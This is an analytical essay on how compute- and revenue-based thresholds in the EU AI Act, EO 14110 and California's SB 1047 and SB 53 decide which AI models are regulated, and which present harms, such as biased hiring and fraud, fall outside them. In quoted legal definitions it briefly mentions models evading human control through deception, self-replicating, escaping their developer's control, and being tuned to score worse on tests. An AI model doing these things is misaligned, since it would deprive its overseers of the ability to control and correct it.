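# Which harms catastrophe-focused AI thresholds leave outside regulation

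## How catastrophe-focused thresholds decide which AI is regulated

Several governments now have laws that put special duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. The European Union's AI Act came first, in 2024, followed by laws in California and New York in late 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together, as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such rules are mainly meant to address rare events with very large losses, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. Legislators mostly identify the models that might do this by how much computation went into training them.

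Catastrophe-focused thresholds target rare disasters by limiting regulation to models above a certain size or harms above a certain scale. Critics object that AI systems already harm people every day, for example through biased hiring tools and automated fraud, and that many of these systems are far too small for the laws to cover. Defenders reply that legislators designed the thresholds only for rare disasters and that other laws cover other harms.

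### Training compute

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's output fits the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

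FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second, so running it for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

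For many language models a short formula gives a good enough estimate. The European Commission (2025) includes it in its guidelines for developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should then change costs about 4 more. So a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs

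6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The EU applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) to those trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The example model's training compute is about 1/120 of that threshold and about 1/1,200 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. To reach the EU threshold without adding parameters, the developer would have to train the model on about 240 trillion tokens.

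| Training compute | What it marks | Rough cost of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | The worked example | $60,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: a model can count as general-purpose | $70,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | $7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California: "frontier model" | $70 million |

The costs are scaled from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for 10^26 operations, which covers chip rental for the final training run but not staff or earlier experiments. The 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that, to qualify, a model above it must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video. The worked example falls just short of 10^23. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which might put the example over the threshold but is too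 small to close a 120-fold gap.

A low FLOP count does not always mean a weak model. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model need not count towards the small one's total. Parameter counts can also mislead, because a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One model in the Commission's sample calculations has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with six times as many parameters, took little more than half of that.

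### Why legislators chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the developer (its headcount, for example), the resources used to build the model (compute), the model itself (its score on a hacking test) or the model's impact (its number of users). Other fields of law often use such rules. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision, as do online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

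The main advantage of compute over other measures is timing. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for tighter security around the project, whereas users can be counted only after release. Cloud companies can also check a compute figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on grounds like these, but they acknowledge that compute is an imprecise guide to danger. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more danger, but each of those links is loose. They therefore want the threshold to serve only as a first filter that triggers closer testing. The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks even this limited role gives compute too much credit.

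*The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives nearly the same account, but with less sympathy. It argues that compute became the stand-in for danger because officials could measure it, whereas intent and the setting in which people use a model are hard to measure. Both accounts attribute the choice of compute largely to measurability.

These thresholds cover very few models. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also advise raising the EU threshold tenfold because the current one covers too many. Epoch AI projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule that covers ten models will not reach the software that a mid-sized employer or a benefits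 office runs.

If legislators lowered the training-compute threshold enough to cover harmful small models, they would also regulate a great many harmless ones. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that AI-assisted fraud and disinformation campaigns need less computing power than ordinary work such as spam detection and biomedical research. The paper looked at access to computing power in general, of which training compute is only one part, but the same problem applies to training thresholds.

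### Two filters: size and harm

A catastrophe-focused law usually has a size trigger, which selects models or developers by compute, cost or revenue, and a definition of the harms those developers must assess, prevent or report. The law doesn't cover harms that fall outside the definition or come from models or developers below the size trigger.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's statute applies to developers of broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties for developers above a revenue threshold. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* put that threshold at $500 million a year and summarised the harm in the bill as death or injury to 50 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law is similar. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*,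 describes a revenue threshold, a compute threshold, and reporting on large-scale harms such as weapons and cyberattacks. California excluded smaller models deliberately; a State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the bill's amendments, along with a narrowing of several definitions.

The EU's definition of harm is wider. It is based on "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The wording quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss includes negative effects on fundamental rights, which can plausibly cover discrimination.

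The same harm can fall outside regulation for different reasons. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a small model that rejects creditworthy people from one ethnic group. In the EU, the harm might fall under the wording on fundamental rights, but the model is too small to meet the compute threshold. If the bank instead built its scoring on a frontier model in California, the model would meet the threshold, but the harm would not meet the definition, because unfair loan refusals are neither mass injury nor property damage. Neither lowering the compute threshold nor widening the definition of harm would cover both cases on its own.

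Use-based rules, by contrast, apply to a system because of what it does, such as ranking job applicants, whatever its size. The AI Act also contains such rules. Heim and Koessler argue that bias in hiring, education and public services calls for them, since compute thresholds usually make no sense for regulating particular uses. They think most requirements in a complete body of AI law should not depend on compute.

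Use-based rules also miss some harms. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted tools with human oversight, although studies find that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. But a use-based rule at least applies at the point where this sort of harm happens. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU threshold, the revoked federal reporting rule of 2023 and Britain's emerging code, and found that none imposes a duty on running a model after training.

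### Exposure

A rough formula shows what a compute count leaves out:

total harm ≈ number of decisions × error rate × harm per error

Suppose a screening tool processes 10 million job applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If each loses $10,000 in wages, the total is $1 billion, the figure in California's definition. But no single rejection looks like a catastrophe, and it isn't clear that lost wages count as "damage" under the statute.

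A very small tool could cause the same 100,000 wrongful rejections. Raman and colleagues note that even a logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that adds up weighted factors to produce a probability, can discriminate severely in credit or hiring. Fitting one with 100 factors, in 100 passes over a million past applications, takes fewer than 10^11 operations, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of the EU threshold.

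Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models attract more users and heavier reliance, so compute carries some information about exposure, including exposure to biased output. This seems right for chatbots, which people choose because they are good. The argument fails for tools that an institution imposes. A job applicant does not choose the employer's hiring software, and the employer may have chosen it because it was cheap.

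The formula also leaves out how errors are distributed across groups. Suppose 10 million people apply, 1 million of them from a minority group, and 1% of all applicants are wrongly rejected. If half of those 100,000 rejections fall on the minority group, 5% of its applicants are wrongly rejected, compared with about 0.6% of everyone else. Raman and colleagues want regulators to weigh this distribution of harm along with its severity, the scale of deployment, and whether people can avoid or contest the system, none of which training compute measures directly.

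Nobody knows precisely how large present harms are in total. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant judged that practical countermeasures would struggle to hold losses from unfair discrimination below $20 billion a year. That is a single opinion with no calculation behind it, but it suggests that many small losses could add up to more than the dollar threshold in a catastrophe statute, even if no single event came near it.

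Legislators can make an AI system's reach a criterion for regulation. The California report notes that the AI Act lets the regulator consider a model's reach, for instance 10,000 registered business users, when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. This provision applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a single-purpose screening tool, regardless of how many people the tool rejects.

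### Three claims inside one criticism

People who say that these laws "ignore real harms" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The coverage claim is that the thresholds miss present harms, meaning harms already documented from systems in use. This description of the thresholds is largely undisputed. Raman and colleagues argue that fairness harms occur at every model size, though they allow that compute may be a rough proxy for some catastrophic risks. Heim and Koessler themselves say that discrimination needs other rules. The dispute is over whether those other rules exist and work.

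The displacement claim is that attention to catastrophe draws legislators, money and staff away from present harms. Raman and colleagues observe that new AI rules have been less specific about fairness than about safety, security and catastrophic risk. Displacement could explain that pattern, but the pattern fits equally well with legislators having thought that discrimination law already covered unfair treatment by AI, or having found fairness too hard to define. Choosing between these explanations would require some idea of what legislators would have done if nobody had proposed a catastrophe bill.

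One objection to the thresholds' legitimacy is that they present a value choice as a technical one. Heim and Koessler ask policymakers to decide first which risks to counter, and then to decide on models, metrics, threshold values and requirements. Measurement can help a great deal with the later decisions, but it can't determine whether fifty deaths in one event deserve a special statute more than 100,000 wrongful rejections do. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that even which models a threshold should capture is difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective. It is less clear whether anyone has hidden the value choice, since California printed its numbers in the bill.

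The coverage claim is the easiest to test against real events. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, automated résumé screening and fraud with cloned voices all involve harm to identifiable people, and four questions apply to each:

1. Would the model have met the size trigger?
2. Would the harm have fitted the harm definition?
3. Did other law apply?
4. Did the victims get a remedy?

The exclusion of a harmful system by both the size trigger and the harm definition does not by itself count against the thresholds. If other law applied and the victims recovered their losses, the exclusion did them no harm, and defenders of the thresholds are right about that case. If no other law applied, there is a real gap. The harder case is when other law applied but the victims did not recover their losses. The imaginary screening tool may well be an example. It fails the size trigger and probably the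 harm definition, and employment discrimination law would apply if the errors fell on a protected group, but Raman and colleagues remark that people who suffer this kind of harm may not realise it has happened to them. A lower compute threshold would not help such an applicant, but a duty on the employer to disclose the tool might.

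## The 2023 US reporting rule and the dispute over size as a measure of danger

The 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law had appeared two years earlier in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Only a few paragraphs of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register deal with the size of a model. In them, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the most powerful models they were training or planned to train.

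### What companies had to report

A company with a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model against theft, and the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws). Until federal guidance on red-teaming existed, the company had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Companies did not have to run these tests, but Heim and Koessler note that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible to the regulator.

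Biden left the final technical criteria to the Commerce Department and set interim ones, which covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. At a third of full speed it would need five weeks. It would reach the biological threshold in less than an hour.

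The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as broadly applicable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The list is open-ended, but a biased hiring tool would fit it poorly, and a simple statistical one has far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

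### Why the biological threshold was lower

The order gives no reasons for either number. Computation doesn't explain the thousandfold gap between them, because an operation spent on protein sequences is the same as one spent on English text. The drafters seem to have started from the harm they feared, a biological weapon, and set the threshold for biological models low enough to cover those that might contribute to it. Specialised biological tools take roughly 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a single threshold at 10^26 would have missed nearly all of them.

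Heim and Koessler are nevertheless unsure whether the lower threshold made sense. Researchers have not established that specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, improve with more compute as regularly as language models do. Data quality matters much more for them. The lower threshold also brings many more organisations into scope, since 10^23 operations cost only about $70,000 at 2024 prices. According to an outside estimate, one model had crossed the biological threshold by July 2024. No developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by then.

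Legislators could set a similar threshold for discrimination, such as 10^10 operations for models trained mainly on job applications. This would cover even the simple logistic regression that can wrongly reject 100,000 people. But almost any model trained on a large set of applications would exceed the threshold, so the number would hardly matter. The rule would select models mainly by their training data, which would make it close to a use-based rule. The biological threshold already worked partly in this way, since it applied only to models trained on a particular kind of data.

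### Civil rights without a compute line

Elsewhere in the order, Biden dealt with present harms and set no minimum model size. He told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights law in cases involving AI. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in automated hiring, and the housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening. The health department had to plan for automated systems in public benefits, including notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. He also encouraged independent regulators to use their full powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

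So the order as a whole addressed these harms, even though its compute threshold did not. But it addressed them more weakly. Developers of very large models had to file reports, while employers, landlords and lenders mostly stood to receive guidance about laws that already bound them. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes the order as applying mainly to government. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Biden considered some harms more important than others, because a president can't rewrite employment or housing law by order and can only encourage independent agencies to act.

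Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending both the reporting duty and the instructions on civil rights. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act remained in force because they are acts of Congress, but agencies no longer had a presidential instruction to explain how such laws apply to tenant-screening software or automated advertising. California's legislators later reused the 10^26 figure without the order's civil-rights provisions.

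### Hooker's objections

Nine months after Biden signed the order, Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. No model then in use met the American threshold, and only a handful met the European one. Hooker concluded that governments were acting on a belief about future models instead of examining the risks of models people were already using.

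She also found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a larger or smaller number. This criticism seems right, since the order contains the figures and a procedure for updating them, but no argument connecting 10^26 operations to a weapon or a cyberattack.

She also presents evidence that size makes some present harms worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and more harmful associations, and they memorise more rare details from their training data, which can expose private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level leaves out many models that show them.

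Hooker's technical argument is that the link between compute and ability is weakening, because better data, better training methods and extra computation at the time of use all let smaller models do more. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperforms. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but its developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion, so by the usual estimate Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's point, since the model trained with more compute performed worse. Governor Newsom gave the possible danger of smaller models as a reason for vetoing a California bill two months later.

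Computation at the time of use has become a larger problem since then. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that tries many answers or reasons at greater length. Heim and Koessler expected smaller effects. They cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and doubted that these would let a model skip several generations. At the upper figure, though, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's fixed threshold, would still perform like one trained with 10^26.

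Hooker wanted governments to replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to the distribution of models released, and to combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. She also asked them to state which future risks justified the attention, since few government staff understand AI and the time they spend on hypothetical models takes time away from existing ones. The executive order had partly met this second request by naming weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. But its opening paragraph also names fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and the order does not explain why only the first group of harms called for mandatory reports from developers.

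### How many models exceed the thresholds now

Hooker's observation that no model met the American threshold soon went out of date. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, includes 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, two of them above 10^26. For the end of 2026, only forecasts are available. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives one from April 2025, and Epoch AI published another a month later.

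| Date | Source | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kumar and Manning, count | about 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI, count | 33 | 2 |
| End of 2026 | Kumar and Manning, forecast | 77 (range 51–119) | 24 (range 12–38) |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI, forecast | not given | about 30 (scenarios 10–80) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well, considering that Epoch AI counts only models it regards as notable. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is about 80 models above the EU threshold and 25 to 30 above the American one. The EU estimate is consistent with reporting from Brussels by Bertuzzi (2026), who wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. He added that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold despite requests from experts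 and governments.

Even the historical counts are rough. Many developers publish too little to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the two models it counts above 10^26 is Claude Opus 4, but its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative, with a probable range that extends down to 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI names another 22 models that might be above 10^25. Developers can calculate their own figures, but outsiders often can't tell which models a law covers.

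The growth in numbers supports part of Hooker's argument. If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates, the largest would now use about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 75 times the American threshold. That threshold was once above every existing model but would now be well below the most advanced ones. A threshold set relative to the largest run would cover a steadier number of models. In its central scenario, Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 of the models released that year to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

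The dispute resumed in Washington in October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Falling costs give this objection some force. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would cut the price of 10^25 operations from $7 million in 2024 to below $2 million by 2028.

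But including more startups would not widen the range of harms covered. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would not bring unfair loan refusals any closer to meeting that test.

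### Heim and Koessler's reply

Heim and Koessler answered Hooker in their 2024 paper. They agree that compute is a crude guide to danger, but they argue that she misjudges the thresholds' purpose and what the existing rules require.

Those who want the threshold only as a first filter think that, beyond a few precautions, what a developer must do about the danger should depend on later tests of the model's abilities. This makes some errors tolerable, because if the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to notify a regulator and run tests, and under the EU's rules it can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The American order required only reports.

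They also defend using compute rather than tests of ability, which are a better guide to danger but require a trained model. A developer can adjust a model to score worse on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting its compute usually makes it less capable, and so less dangerous. Compute also tracks cost, so a company that can pay for a training run above the threshold can afford to report on it, while small firms and university groups stay out of scope.

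Heim and Koessler think it was reasonable to choose a threshold that no model had yet reached. The abilities of models beyond the current frontier are the hardest to predict, so a government may want to hear about those models first. The EU chose to include models at the frontier as well, which catches more of the risky ones but also more harmless ones. These considerations explain why a government might put a threshold above or below today's best models, but not why the number should be 10^26 rather than 3 × 10^26, and Heim and Koessler admit to high uncertainty about the right level.

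They argue that other rules should deal with present harms. They want use-based rules for discrimination, and they would apply privacy and copyright rules to every general-purpose model, since those problems can arise at any size. Liability and criminal law, which apply after harm has happened, should in their view not depend on compute. This scheme covers Hooker's two main examples, bias and privacy, as well as fraud, which is already a crime.

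### How far the reply succeeds

The reply is a convincing defence of the design. Hooker shows that compute predicts danger poorly, but a poor predictor can still be a useful first filter if the later tests are good and few dangerous models fall below the threshold. The second condition looks less secure than it did in 2024, because models can gain capability from extra computation when they are used. This is a problem for the thresholds' own purpose of catching models capable of catastrophe, separate from the issue of discrimination.

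Heim and Koessler's reply about coverage depends on whether the other rules exist. They defend compute thresholds as one part of a larger framework and cite the EU's AI Act as an example of the whole. A well-designed framework would include a rule for hiring tools, but that rule doesn't help a person harmed by a small hiring tool unless it is in force. The Act does regulate particular uses, although the EU has postponed the rules most relevant to discrimination. The United States had a weaker version in 2023, when the same order contained both the compute threshold and the instructions on civil rights. After January 2025, it had older anti-discrimination statutes and, before long, state laws with a compute threshold.

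Still, the threshold does not cause the gap, since repealing California's 10^26 figure would not give any job applicant a new right. Heim and Koessler's argument supports passing a compute threshold alongside rules on use, but it is no reason to think the threshold alone is enough.

Their paper also leaves open whether compute indicates how much discrimination to expect, even among general-purpose models. They argue that more capable models reach more people, but add in a footnote that such models may also fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

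### Regulating by context or by company

Two proposals from 2025 would move regulation away from the size of individual models. Kevin Frazier and Andrew Reddie argued for regulating AI according to the context in which people use it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating the companies that develop the most advanced models.

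The risk of discrimination depends heavily on context. The same language model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants, and only the second use can lead to someone being denied a job. A context-based rule in effect regulates how a model is used, so the model's size doesn't matter. It can also put duties on the employer, who knows which applicants the tool rejected, as well as on the developer, who may never see them. Its weakness is that legislators have to list the contexts in advance, and people can start using a general-purpose model in new ones faster than legislators can amend the list.

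Ball and Ramakrishnan would make duties depend on a feature of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. This would address several of the problems Hooker raised. A company could not escape the duties by training a smaller model and running it for longer, because the law would no longer count operations model by model. The duties could also cover how the company guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally before release. California's revenue threshold is a limited version of this idea, since it adds duties for developers with the highest revenue but still requires a model above 10^26 operations.

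Their proposal targets the same dangers as the compute thresholds and would do little about discrimination. A small vendor of hiring software spends far too little on research to be covered. A frontier company would be covered, and its small models might be too, but a biased output would matter legally only if the duties extended to discrimination. The table applies the different triggers to three examples.

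| What triggers the rule | Biased hiring tool from a small vendor | Fraud using a frontier company's chatbot | Fraud using a small voice-cloning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower compute threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP | Not covered | Covered if the harm definition includes fraud | Probably not covered |
| A threshold that moves with the largest models | Not covered | Covered if the harm definition includes fraud | Not covered |
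| The size of the company | Not covered | Covered if the harm definition includes fraud | Covered only if a large developer made the model and the harm definition includes fraud |
| The context of use | Covered if the law lists hiring | Covered if the law binds a business involved | Covered if the law binds a business involved |

Only the context-based approach covers the hiring tool. It is harder to apply to fraud, because the person using the system is a criminal who will not carry out a risk assessment or notify a regulator. A context-based rule has to bind somebody else, such as the company that sells the voice-cloning service, the telephone network that carries the call or the bank that sends the money. The company-based approach could cover fraud committed with a large developer's chatbot if legislators added fraud to the harms that the developer must guard against. It would not cover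 a criminal running a small, freely available model on a home computer, and in that case the bank may be the only business able to stop the payment.

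## California's definition of catastrophe and the laws that copied it

Whatever size threshold legislators choose, they must also define the harm that developers above it have to guard against. Legislators in other states have copied California's definition, which took California two attempts to enact. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, exactly a year later.

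### SB 1047

The vetoed bill, whose text appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered only models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost condition was stricter. At that rate, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and it would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 by 2028 if the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. The effective threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper, which partly answers Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers.

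The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms", which it listed as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same casualties or damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
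- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definitions did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". The last item could cover some harms that the drafters had not foreseen, but those harms still had to concern public safety and security, and biased loan decisions probably don't.

Before training a model, a developer covered by the bill would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required an independent audit every year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to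 public safety.

### Newsom's veto

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly to the bill's choice of which systems to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

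If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate more models, including those of the startups and universities that SB 1047 did not cover. Newsom made the argument about small models but did not propose this remedy, and in the same message he worried about curtailing innovation.

His argument about context is stronger, but only for some harms. The setting in which people use a system helps predict the risk of discrimination, but it is much less useful for predicting the risk of a biological weapon. A would-be terrorist can use a chatbot that a company offers for homework help, and the danger then comes from the user's purpose. Newsom was right that the bill did not address critical decisions about people, but this doesn't show that it would have failed against weapons and cyberattacks.

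The dozen other bills also weaken Newsom's complaint about context. If separate statutes deal with known risks, a catastrophe bill doesn't need to, which is close to Heim and Koessler's own defence of compute thresholds. However, those statutes may not have dealt with the known risks adequately. The current risks Newsom named were threats to democracy, misinformation and deepfakes, online privacy, critical infrastructure and workforce disruption. He mentioned fairness as a principle but did not list discrimination or fraud.

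Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, replied that people were already attempting the harms it listed. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks attacks on infrastructure are purely speculative, but it doesn't show that very large models were making the attempts more dangerous. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill targeted models so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

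### SB 53

After the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised legislators to decide what they wanted a policy to achieve and then choose a threshold to fit that aim. It also recommended a way to update thresholds, by changing either the number or what it measures.

SB 53 follows much of this advice. In the statute, the legislature says it aims to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

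The cost condition is gone, so the threshold no longer rises as computing gets cheaper. If the price trend above continues, a startup could reach 10^26 operations for less than $20 million by 2028, but it would have only the lighter duties unless it also met the revenue threshold.

Under the statute, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a harm meeting all of these conditions:

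1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses of over $1 billion.
2. It arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

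The legislature explicitly excluded several things, including lawful activity of the federal government, however many people it harms. It also excluded falls in the value of shares, so a stock-market crash set off by an AI system would not in itself reach the $1 billion figure.

The definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help cause 100,000 deaths. The expected loss is 100 deaths, twice the figure in the statute, but it is unclear from the text whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material". Two developers could make the same estimate and disagree about whether the risk belongs in their plans.

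An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, required death or serious injury to more than 100 people. Lowering that number to 50 widened the definition, but the findings at the head of the statute don't explain either number. They also don't explain why property damage had to reach $1 billion, twice the sum in SB 1047.

California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "catastrophic risk", so the law requires a regular review of which developers it covers but not of which harms they must consider.

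Both of Newsom's complaints about the scope of SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It covers only very large models, and it ignores the setting in which people use them. The legislature did concede in a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The biggest change was a lighter burden on developers, since SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models and has no shutdown or audit requirement. Newsom signed it, which suggests that the burden had mattered more to him than the gaps in coverage.

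### Three invented events

The following examples show the definition's effect. Each assumes that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, its developer has over $500 million in revenue, and the model acted without meaningful human oversight. These assumptions make it as easy as possible for the harm to qualify.

| Condition | A cyberattack seriously injures 51 people | 500,000 separate frauds take $3,000 each | A hiring system wrongly rejects 1 million applicants |
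|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property | Met, by one person | Met only in total ($1.5 billion) | Doubtful, since lost wages may not be property |
| Single incident | Met | Not met | Probably not met |
| Listed cause | Met (cyberattack) | Met (theft by false pretense) | Not met |
| Result | Covered | Excluded by the single-incident condition | Excluded by the list of causes |

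The cyberattack qualifies only narrowly. It would not qualify if it caused 50 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage, because the two kinds of loss can't be combined under the statute. It would also not qualify if a human hacker had directed the model throughout, since a cyberattack counts only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 was broader in this respect because it included attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model only supplied precise instructions.

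The statute names theft by false pretense, which means getting someone's property by lying to them, so it covers the type of harm in the fraud example. But each theft is about 1/333,000 of the required sum, and the losses reach $1.5 billion only when added together. The statute doesn't define "incident", so a prosecutor might argue that a single AI agent running the whole campaign had caused a single incident. That argument would be hopeless if thousands of unrelated criminals had each used the model, and the case would probably also fail the requirement that the model act without human oversight.

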